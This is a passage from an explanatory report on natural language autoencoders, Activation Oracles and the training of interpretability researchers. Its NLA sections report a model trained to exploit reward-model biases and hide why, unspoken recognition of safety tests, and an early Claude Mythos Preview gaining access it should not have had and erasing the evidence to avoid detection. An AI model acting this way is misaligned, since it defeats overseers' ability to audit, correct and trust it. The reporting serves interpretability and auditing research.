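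Bauer and colleagues also retrained the oracle. They replaced many of its training questions with ones about what the target would write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the preceding text alone, and they supplied activations from several layers. The oracle's score on their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They suggest sampling ten answers and accepting one only if at least eight samples agree on it. On Taboo, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left four fifths of the questions unanswered. Oracles trained for particular tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them, much as sparse autoencoders had failed to beat ordinary probes in Kantamneni's last MIT study.

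### A round trip through English

An oracle is useful only when the researcher knows what to ask. NLAs remove the need for a question by having one model describe an activation and a second rebuild it from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have contained much of the same information.

The model that writes the description is called the activation verbalizer, and the one that rebuilds the activation is the activation reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer under study. If h is an activation, z the verbalizer's description and AR(z) the rebuilt activation, training minimises the reconstruction loss:

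L = average of |h − AR(z)|²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50, an NLA with an error of 0.15 has an FVE of 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1.

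If training starts from plain copies of the target, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, or an error of 0.30 to 0.35 in the example above.

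The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. If the reconstructor's error is 0.12 for one description and 0.20 for another, the update makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, and a penalty stops the verbalizer from drifting too far from its original style. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

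The loss doesn't require the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean, so the two models could develop a private code in which, say, the order of the paragraphs carries information. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

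Kantamneni is a joint first author, but according to the acknowledgements, Fraser-Taliente invented the original method while an Anthropic Fellow. Two other researchers had proposed something similar in 2023, and Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. The acknowledgements also thank Gurnee and Asher Parker-Sartori, who worked with Michaud and Tegmark on narrow AI, for early conversations. Although former members and collaborators of Tegmark's group worked on the project or discussed it early on, there is no sign that the central idea came from MIT.

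### Russian replies and a rigged calculator

Anthropic first used NLAs in earnest on Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue for Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

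The descriptions read as though the model was fixed on the idea that the user's real first language was Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. They also checked five transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well in advance and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

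In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this, showing features for numbers ending in 91 while Claude was still reading the question.

The Russian case is the more convincing of the two because the NLA led to a specific prediction about files the researchers had not yet found. They might eventually have found the faulty examples by searching for replies in the wrong language, but the NLA gave them a reason to look for translated prompts.

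### Unspoken awareness of tests

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Claude sometimes writes that a scenario looks artificial, but it could represent this without writing it. In one well-known scenario, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

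To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each of Claude's transcripts. They counted a transcript as test-aware if a grading model flagged at least one description. By this measure, Claude was test-aware in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The figure for real conversations on claude.ai was below 1%, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

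These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If the NLA produced a false alarm on one token in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by chance. The low figure for real conversations suggests false alarms are rarer than that. But the researchers also counted descriptions such as "consistent with swebench task format", and recognising a famous benchmark's format is not quite the same as suspecting a test.

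As expected, the measure rose on all six evaluations when the researchers pushed Claude's activations towards a representation of being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting prompts to sound more like real users lowered it or left it unchanged on eleven evaluations, although several of those differences were within the noise. On the blackmail test, however, the NLA detected less awareness than Claude's written reasoning showed, partly because the 50 tokens sampled were a small part of a very long answer. The measure is more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often Claude recognises a test.

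### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an investigator who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study, in which a team led by Marks trained it on documents describing an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Marks's team then trained the model to exploit most of those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why.

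Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as the auditor and could question the target and use whichever tools the researchers allowed. It succeeded if it discovered that the target knew of these biases in reward models and was exploiting them. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without one, even when they had sparse autoencoders. In a typical success, the auditor noticed an odd habit, ran the NLA over the reply and found a description that mentioned "known reward model biases".

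An auditor with an NLA still failed more than five times out of six. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. They raised the win rate for auditors who could search all the training data, but not for those who could search only the pretraining text. That text contained the invented documents, and a simple search often found them almost at once. The results also depended on the layer. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer never mentioned reward models, though they did mention some of the individual biases. An auditor facing an unfamiliar problem wouldn't know which layer to choose.

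### Invented details

In the auditing game, the auditor could check a promising description by questioning the target further. Such checks are necessary because NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. For a text about Korean history, one description included a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They recommend reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

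They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) saw the rate rise when they retrained NLAs on three open models. They think the loss is partly responsible, because it rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, true or not.

The loss also fails to reward some useful information. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west with equal probability, and a description correctly narrows it to north or south. The reconstructor has to make a single guess, and its best guess is the average of the possible directions, which is zero both before and after the description rules out east and west. The description therefore doesn't reduce the loss. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy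 of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, for example, a description that rules out east makes the noise much easier to remove.

The table gives the share of claims in the descriptions that the source text contradicted or did not support:

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Lek and colleagues' retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
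|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

By this measure, even the improved descriptions are mostly unsupported. The measure may understate their accuracy somewhat, because it checks every claim against the text the model has already processed, and an NLA can also correctly describe what the model predicts will come next. The descriptions still contained real information. Given only a released NLA's description, another language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

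Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same distinction philosophically in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with a released NLA, using its reconstructor to compare pairs of descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the right description above one of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. This second result is weaker than it looks, because it rests on 35 cases and treats the NLA's own descriptions as true, although many of them already contain errors.

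### Interventions and cost

NLAs allow an unusually simple causal intervention. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's descriptions mention rabbits before that line begins. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

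This kind of steering works only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines are garbled. The researchers suggest that Claude's plan may matter most at another layer or may be spread over several tokens. A similar edit worked on a prompt that asked for an odd number but offered a reward for even ones. Claude normally gave an even number, and changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This is better evidence that the description captured something Claude was using, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But Claude's behaviour on this prompt is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

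NLAs also take far more compute than linear probes. Reinforcement learning on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, and the NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Does the text add anything?

In August 2026, Kantamneni and Marks, with Karvonen and Euan Ong, gave both tools a tougher test in *Would this change your answer?* They gave an AI predictor a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Some predictors had only the transcript, while others could also consult an Activation Oracle or an NLA up to five times. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that the tools gave no improvement over the transcript alone.

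Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They looked for tasks where NLAs would be more useful, such as identifying an essay writer's native language. For nearly every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B answered better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the essay alone. An auditor with a stronger model may therefore not need the NLA for this kind of question.

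They also improved the method by having their NLA read activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. In a short final stage of training, another model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made the claims considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found that results on every test improved during the first 100 training steps, but some later got worse even as reconstruction continued to improve. A high FVE is therefore not a reliable sign of a useful NLA.

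Other researchers have tried to make the descriptions easier to check. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) scores them with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained alongside the verbalizer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) first recovers the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions about that text. This method recovered details better than the best alternative, by up to 9.3 percentage points. Because it relies on text inversion, it seems better suited to finding out what a model has read than what the model has concluded from it.

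Anthropic continues to use NLAs despite these problems. Its researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access it should not have had and then removed the evidence, the NLAs' text described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

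### What carried over from MIT

The rabbit experiment follows the same logic as Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on addition, in which they inserted activations built from the helix formula into the model. Both experiments test a description by checking whether an activation built from it has the predicted effect.

Anyone can calculate a point on the helix from its formula, but the NLA has no such formula. Its translation depends on billions of parameters, and nobody can easily trace why a phrase produces a particular activation. The NLA work also mostly lacks tasks with known answers, because nobody has a correct list of what Claude represents while it reads an email. Planted secrets are a partial substitute, since the researchers know what the auditor should find.

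*Would this change your answer?* is even closer to Kantamneni's work at MIT. Like the sparse autoencoder study, it tests whether new tools improve on a strong baseline and finds that they don't, though this time Kantamneni had helped build the tools. Comparing a method with a simple baseline is ordinary good practice, so this similarity alone doesn't prove influence. The reuse of the group's data is a more specific link. *Activation Oracles* uses Marks and Tegmark's statements for training and takes four of its seven held-out classification tests from the sparse autoencoder study. But Marks and Kantamneni were co-authors, so this is stronger evidence that they brought their own materials with them than that Anthropic adopted the group's methods.

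### What needed a company

Much of this research can be done outside a frontier company, though the audits are harder to reproduce. Anthropic released its NLA training code and several trained NLAs, and Lek and colleagues, most of them at European universities, repeated the training on models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

| Work | What it required | Repeated on open models? |
|---|---|---|
| Training Activation Oracles | 10 to 90 GPU-hours | Yes, on Qwen, Gemma and Llama |
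| Training NLAs | Reinforcement learning with two copies of the target | Yes, on several models |
| Finding planted secrets | A model with a known secret | Yes with oracles, and with NLAs on Taboo |
| Explaining the Russian replies | Unreleased versions of Claude and its training data | None found |
| Comparing test awareness with real use | Claude's activations and users' conversations | None found |

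A university group could probably afford the 576 GPU-hours that reinforcement learning took on Gemma-3-27B, although the clock network needed far less compute and ran on a laptop chip. Such a group could not have confirmed the cause of the Russian replies, because doing so required finding the faulty examples in Anthropic's private training data.

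## What universities contribute to training interpretability researchers

At MIT, Kantamneni learned to test explanations of activations on models that anyone can download, and then went on to work with Anthropic's private models and data. This suggests a division of labour in which universities train researchers and companies supply the data, but other interpretations are possible. Tegmark's group may have attracted students who would have done well anywhere, or Neel Nanda and other mentors outside MIT may have taught the skills that mattered most to employers. Some observers also see such moves as part of a brain drain, in which companies hire the people who would otherwise have taught the next generation. More than one of these interpretations may be right, and judging them would require evidence from beyond a handful of MIT careers.

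### Training or selection

Michaud's early record is the best argument that the group's alumni succeeded partly because it selected strong students. Besides undergraduate work on AI safety and astronomy, he lists a 2020 paper with Erik Hoel and another researcher that used information theory to study cause and effect inside neural networks. That work is close to interpretability, and it came before he started his doctorate in 2021. A student with that record would probably have done well under many supervisors.

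Doctoral programmes try to admit people who are likely to do well. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that computing departments in the United States and Canada received about 47,000 doctoral applications and made about 6,000 offers. One person can send many applications, so an applicant's chance of getting in somewhere is better than one in eight, but any single department still turns most people away. Some of the credit when a department's graduates do well therefore belongs to its admissions committee.

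The evidence that the group trained these researchers is the work they did at MIT before anyone from a company worked with them. Engels had led the paper on circular features before his project with Nanda. Kantamneni wrote the addition paper with only Tegmark, and it already shows the habits he took to Anthropic. Michaud had co-written two papers on grokking and proposed the quantization model well before he went to Goodfire. The group could evidently take a student from an idea to a finished interpretability paper without outside help, though this doesn't show that another group would have done it worse.

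Timing may explain some of the success claimed in both accounts. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Nanda attributed his own rise mostly to luck. He joined mechanistic interpretability when it was exciting but tiny, and he thinks people who enter a fast-growing field early can quickly become some of its most experienced members, largely regardless of ability. Tegmark's students also arrived early. An equally good student who starts now will compete with hundreds of people with several years of experience.

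A fair test of what the group's training contributed would compare its students with similar students who applied to the group but studied elsewhere. Six former students are too few for this comparison, even if someone traced all of those other applicants.

### What mentoring programmes measure

MATS has far more alumni than any one research group, and it has published several reports on them. These include a 2024 alumni survey, a report on the winter 2023–24 cohort, and a report on a four-month extension that followed that cohort.

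| What MATS measured | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni of the first four programmes | 78% doing alignment work |
| Winter 2023–24 cohort | 63 fellows and 20 mentors | 52% of presentations featured interpretability |
| Extension, April to July 2024 | 36 fellows, with surveys of 16 and 18 people | 75% had published results in some form |
| Alumni survey, 2025 | 123 alumni who chose to reply | Better skills and a stronger CV were the benefits they named most |
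| Recruitment notices for summer 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | About 80% working in AI safety or security |

The 2024 survey is the most informative because MATS gives the response rate, 46%. The true share doing alignment work could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the people who didn't respond were doing it, to about 90%, if all of them were. The 78% of respondents counted as doing alignment work includes the 29% who described themselves as doing alignment research independently, which can mean anything from a funded project to a gap between jobs.

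MATS now advertises the 80% figure next to a total of 446 fellows. According to another MATS notice, the figure excludes everyone who finished in 2025 or later. This is reasonable because people need time to find work, but it also leaves out those who faced the most competition for jobs. MATS doesn't explain in either notice how it traced the alumni or what counts as working in the field.

Even a perfect count of alumni working in AI safety would not measure the programme's effect. If 80% of alumni work in the field and 60% would have done so anyway, MATS is responsible for 20 percentage points. MATS asked alumni what would have happened without it. Of those who answered, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened, but "possibly" is a weak word, and people are poor at judging what they would otherwise have done. Their answers about jobs were more specific. Among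 alumni who had got past a first job interview, 49% said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them credentials an employer could recognise, and 8% said it had made no difference.

MATS also selects hard. An unsigned analysis of MATS admissions describes about 2,200 applications for roughly 120 places in the summer of 2026, or one place for every 18 applicants. For projects that involve experiments, each applicant received a score:

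score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The programme used a language model to grade applicants. It multiplied the mark for research skills by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. With equal marks for everything, an applicant from a distant field would score a fifth lower in total than someone already working on the subject. About 600 applicants went through to the mentors, who ranked them and made the offers.

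A filter like this favours people who can already do research, so their later success is weak evidence that MATS taught them how. The filter also produces a waiting list of applicants whom mentors narrowly passed over. Comparing them with the last people admitted would give much better evidence, because the two groups should be very similar. If they have similar jobs three years later, selection explains most of the programme's record. If the fellows have much better jobs, MATS made a difference, although this could come from its reputation as well as its teaching.

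The same analysis reports the 2025 survey and notes that satisfied and successful alumni were the most likely to reply. Respondents named increased skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The analysis concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, but this holds only if the last three counts are combined, since skill was the most common single answer. Its figures on employers are unreliable. They place 100% of one group of 18 at frontier companies and 94% at AI safety organisations, so the categories must overlap heavily or contain errors.

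### What an outside mentor adds

There is a rough count of everyone Nanda has taught, but no equivalent for the MIT group. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, estimated that Nanda had taught about 50 people over four years, of whom seven were doing important work at frontier AI companies. That is 14%, compared with two of Tegmark's six former students. The comparison is not very meaningful, since many of the 50 had only just finished, several others had gone into government or regulatory roles, and the two groups overlap. But the count does show that most people who worked with Nanda were not at a frontier company in 2025, which is easy to forget when looking only at Engels, Gurnee and Kantamneni.

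In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda (2025) argues that newcomers find it hardest to come up with good research ideas, so a mentor supplies them at first. The mentor also looks for flaws in the results and says when to give up on a project. Nanda was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. This description fits a good doctoral supervisor as well as a MATS mentor. Nanda considers academia dysfunctional but thinks its apprenticeship system survives for good reason.

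The two differ in references. Nanda complains that reference writers, especially in the United States, routinely exaggerate, so a hiring manager can trust only references from people they know. A MATS mentor often knows the people who are hiring. Nanda had seen Engels's work first-hand, so he needed no reference for him. By early September 2025, Nanda was calling Engels a new starter on his team.

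Nanda also thinks the training he recommends is often enough for an academic lab but not for a company. Most industry labs expect much stronger engineering skills, because a new researcher must work in a large codebase with hundreds of others. He knows of no quick way to learn to do this outside such a codebase. A student in Tegmark's group who ran small networks on a laptop would have had little practice at it. This may be the largest gap in what a physics group can teach, and a three-month mentoring project fills only part of it.

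Outside mentors therefore seem to have been decisive for some people but not others. Nanda mentored Gurnee before Gurnee published with Tegmark, so Nanda deserves much of the credit for Gurnee's start in the field. Engels and Kantamneni had outside mentoring after their first papers, and it probably led them to make stricter comparisons with simple baselines and introduced them to people at companies. The effects of university teaching and outside mentoring are also hard to separate because many students get both at once. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 48% of MATS fellows were studying for a degree.

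### Is a PhD necessary?

Nanda has only an undergraduate degree, and joked to 80,000 Hours that the most important thing he did was avoid wasting five years on a PhD. In a summary of the interview, Wiblin quotes him as saying it is "completely false" that people need to finish one. Nanda suggests treating a PhD as a place to learn and leaving as soon as something better comes along.

His written guide is more balanced. He says a PhD offers the freedom to spend years on a subject no company would fund, and the chance to learn to set one's own research agenda. Companies often set agendas from the top, though this varies between teams. The drawbacks he lists are the four to six years that a person could have spent at a company, low pay, the luck involved in getting a good supervisor, and pressure to publish that discourages researchers from admitting the limits of their work. He concludes that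 a PhD is right for some people, and admits that his own career biases him.

Simon, Michaud and colleagues give newcomers similar advice about qualifications in their 2026 paper on learning mechanics. They say no particular academic background is required, only a firm grasp of undergraduate mathematics, some familiarity with deep learning and a wish to learn. They too think academic incentives misdirect researchers, because conference reviewers tend to reward technical complexity over simple ideas that others can use. They advise running experiments often and trying several problems before settling on one, as most of them did.

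Simon and colleagues disagree with Nanda about the purpose of the research. In his guide, Nanda recommends testing methods on practical tasks, while they warn that adding a practical benefit to a scientific paper usually dilutes the science. They also urge newcomers to learn the tools of older fields, such as statistical physics and random matrix theory, which take years to master. A physics PhD teaches these tools well, but is a slow way to learn to build probes for Gemini. So whether someone needs a PhD depends partly on which kind of research they want to do.

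Nanda told 80,000 Hours that anyone entering a field without using language models was making a mistake, since the models were already good at junior-level work. He noticed that his MATS scholars had improved greatly within six months and gave much of the credit to better models. Simon and colleagues agree that a newcomer can get quite far by reading and talking to AI, but say that it doesn't replace a human mentor. If they are right, what a university offers will shift from explaining the basics toward judging which problems are worth a year's work.

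The careers of Tegmark's students are consistent with Nanda's view. Neither of the two at frontier companies is known to have finished a doctorate, while Liu, who did finish, became a professor. MATS's 2024 survey also fits his view, since 80% of the respondents had no doctorate. But a group that trains people for research in companies need not give its students the same advice as one that trains future professors.

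### Are companies draining universities?

Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reported fears of an academic brain drain and noted that 70% of new PhDs in AI-related subjects took private-sector jobs in 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has newer figures for the United States and Canada and disputes the brain drain account. The share of new AI PhDs going to industry fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. The report's summary says this share stayed flat, but its chart shows that only the number of people did, with 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024. Academia took 79 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 145 in 2024, an increase that accounts for 66 of the 80 additional graduates.

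The change may already have reversed. The AI Index takes its numbers from the Taulbee survey, whose latest edition includes results for another year. Those results cover all computing PhDs, not just those in AI.

| Graduates | Year | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs, US and Canada | 2022 | 77% | 22% |
| New AI PhDs, US and Canada | 2024 | 65% | 33% |
| All computing PhDs, 63 departments | 2024 | 54.8% | 40.1% |
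| All computing PhDs, 63 departments | 2025 | 61.4% | 33.1% |
| All computing PhDs, all US departments that replied | 2025 | 61.7% | 32.2% |

The 63 departments are those that supplied complete figures every year from 2020. Their industry share was 60.4% in 2020 and 63.1% in 2022, so 2024 looks more like a dip than the start of a trend. The AI figures for 2025 could still turn out differently.

The percentages also leave out graduates whose jobs are unknown. In 2025, that was 578 of the 2,093 computing PhD graduates from US departments. Depending on where they went, the true industry share could be between 45% and 72%. Some departments don't reply to the survey. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the survey's average response rate at 73% for US institutions. A federal survey of doctoral graduates themselves has always had a response rate above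 90%.

The survey covers only computing departments, which is the more serious problem for interpretability. Michaud and Liu earned their doctorates in physics, so neither appears in it. The survey also records only a graduate's first job, so someone who takes a postdoc and joins Anthropic two years later counts as having gone into academia.

None of these figures measures the shortage of teachers that a brain drain would cause. That would require data on departing professors and unfilled university posts. Among people close to Tegmark's group, the evidence is mixed. Three of the former fellows that IAIFI lists are assistant professors, at Harvard, New York University and the University of California, Los Angeles, compared with two at frontier companies. Liu can now train his own students. Nanda, Engels and Marks also teach newcomers from inside companies, so someone who leaves a university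 doesn't necessarily stop teaching, but they choose fewer students and teach them for months rather than years.

Doctoral programmes have also been a main way for foreign researchers to reach American companies, a role that a mentoring programme can't easily fill. In 2024, 55% of people earning US doctorates in AI software subjects were not US residents, according to Stanford HAI. Of the people who earned computing PhDs from US departments in 2025 and whose location the Computing Research Association knew, about 93% took their first job in the country. Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to fall because the US government has revoked student visas and discouraged international enrolment. New enrolments in computer science doctorates at the 63 departments have also fallen, from a peak of 1,714 in 2021 to 1,446 in 2025, even as the number of doctorates awarded reached a record.

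### Other routes into the field

David Bau's group at Northeastern University is the closest comparison with Tegmark's, and some researchers have worked with both. Marks was a postdoc at Northeastern when he wrote the truth study with Tegmark, so Northeastern has at least as good a claim as MIT to credit for preparing him for Anthropic. Bau, Marks and Michaud then worked together on sparse feature circuits. Eric Todd and Sheridan Feucht, who each led one of Goodfire's 2026 studies of number representations, also came from Bau's group. Bau is a computer scientist, so companies clearly value other preparation besides a physicist's way of working. Both groups are willing to open up a trained network and change something inside it, and both keep in steady contact with people outside their own university.

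Zhengxuan Wu took a more conventional path, completing a computer science dissertation at Stanford in 2026 and now working on interpretability at Google DeepMind. Wu had also spent a few years learning about space combustion and cloud computing. The specialised doctorate led straight to a matching job, as a defender of the PhD would hope. But Wu also had co-authors outside the university. In 2025, Wu and Aryaman Arora wrote a study of circuits in language models with Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce published it.

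Stefan Heimersheim came to interpretability from astronomy. According to FAR.AI's *Stefan Heimersheim* page, he studied a radio signal from the early universe and methods of statistical inference for his Cambridge PhD. He then worked at Apollo Research and FAR.AI, both AI safety non-profits when he joined, and moved to Google DeepMind after February 2026. His background is close to Tegmark's, but he changed fields without joining a university group that studied neural networks.

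Heimersheim's publications also show that researchers can run small experiments outside universities. In one, he and his colleagues examined a toy model that seemed to compute more than its size should allow, and traced the apparent gain to a flaw in how the task mixed its labels. In another, they removed a standard component from GPT-2 models by retraining them, with very little loss of performance. Either study could have come from Tegmark's group. Non-profits gave him time, colleagues and a salary for this work, as a doctoral programme also does.

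| Person | Academic training | Before the company | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels | MIT, with Tegmark | MATS project | Google DeepMind |
| Marks | Postdoc at Northeastern, with Bau | Joint papers with Tegmark and Michaud | Anthropic |
| Wu | Computer science PhD, Stanford | Joint study with Transluce | Google DeepMind |
| Heimersheim | Astronomy PhD, Cambridge | Apollo Research and FAR.AI | Google DeepMind |

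All four did publishable interpretability research with people outside their home institution before a frontier company hired them. Because this sample again includes only people who were hired, it can't prove that outside work caused the hiring. But it is evidence against giving any one university group most of the credit.

### What researchers can study without a frontier company

Much of the field's evidence comes from models that anyone can download. Most of the university studies described so far used activations from Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and the choice keeps growing. Stanford HAI reports that uploads to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have tripled since 2023. Simon and colleagues point out that deep learning is unusually open to experiment, because a researcher can record every weight and activation and repeat the whole training run.

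The compute cost is often modest too. MATS gives each fellow $12,000 for compute over 12 weeks. At $3 per GPU-hour, that buys 4,000 hours, enough to train an Activation Oracle or the NLA for Gemma-3-27B several times, but not to pretrain a competitive language model.

The models that matter most to safety researchers are mostly inaccessible to outsiders. According to the United Nations University, industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. Companies no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the largest models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An outsider can question such a model through its public interface but can't read its activations or see how millions of people use it.

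Shared infrastructure solves part of this problem. Bau leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs large open models on shared machines. A researcher writes a short program that reads or changes chosen activations, sends it to the service and gets back only the results. A student with a laptop can then intervene on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and many projects can use one copy of the model. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people build and inspect attribution graphs in a browser. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides trained sparse autoencoders, so researchers don't have to train their own.

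These services mainly help groups poorer than MIT, because users don't need to own expensive hardware. They don't give access to a closed model or its training data. Fully open models such as OLMo are the most useful for questions about training data, because their developers publish the training text as well as the weights. A university group could plant mistranslated examples in that text, retrain the model and test whether an NLA leads an investigator back to them. This would be a fairer test of the method than the Russian case, because the researchers would know in advance what to look for and could count the failures.

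Academics are also free to publish results that embarrass a method's inventors. Kantamneni and Engels's negative study of sparse autoencoders is one example, although company researchers sometimes publish such results too, as Nanda did by taking part in that study. But independent groups could check Anthropic's NLAs for false claims only because Anthropic had released them, so this kind of outside criticism depends partly on what companies choose to share.

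### The dispute over working at frontier companies

Tegmark has campaigned for years against the course frontier AI companies are taking. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which he chairs, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter described an out-of-control race to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. In October 2025, the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support.

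Engels and Kantamneni work for companies that are trying to build ever more capable systems. Their jobs don't directly conflict with either document, because neither calls for researchers to refuse work at AI companies, and the 2023 letter called for developers to focus on making existing systems safer and easier to interpret. People disagree about whether doing that work inside a frontier company reduces the danger or helps the company build more capable systems faster.

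Nanda argues for doing safety research inside AI companies. He told 80,000 Hours that the goal of safety research is to have models that do what people want, which is also what customers want. Models that cheat on tasks or invent facts are less safe and worse products. He therefore rejects the complaint that safety work is bad if it makes a model more useful, and says that safety work that never does so is probably bad. He accepts that some projects help safety much more than they help general capabilities, and that researchers should take this into account.

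One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey paused a PhD to join Anthropic, hoping to do alignment research that would inform the safety policies of Anthropic and others. The respondent also wanted experience with frontier models, career capital and savings. Access to a company's deployed models is a further reason to work there, since only people at Google could put misuse probes into Gemini.

Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same overlap. Nanda says people in the safety community often ask him whether such work is really capabilities research. He also anticipates the sharper objection that if a safety method improves a product, the company has every reason to develop it anyway, so a researcher who joins for the sake of safety may add little. Safety work may also speed up the race that the 2023 letter described. For example, a probe that blocks requests for cyberattacks prevents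 harm, but it may also make a company willing to release a stronger model sooner. If companies disclose less about their models each year, more of what their safety researchers learn may also stay secret, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published much of the work described here.

Some critics also worry that people who join for safety will drift into making models more capable. MATS found little sign of this in 2024, when one of the 72 alumni who answered its survey reported working on capabilities. Two more alumni working on capabilities replied after the cut-off, and MATS had at first published a higher figure because it counted two people who had not finished the programme in time. Respondents chose their own categories, though, and MATS explained that those on safety teams at the large AI companies generally ticked "alignment" and some also ticked "capabilities". Counting these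 labels therefore can't show whether their work makes the AI race safer or speeds it up.
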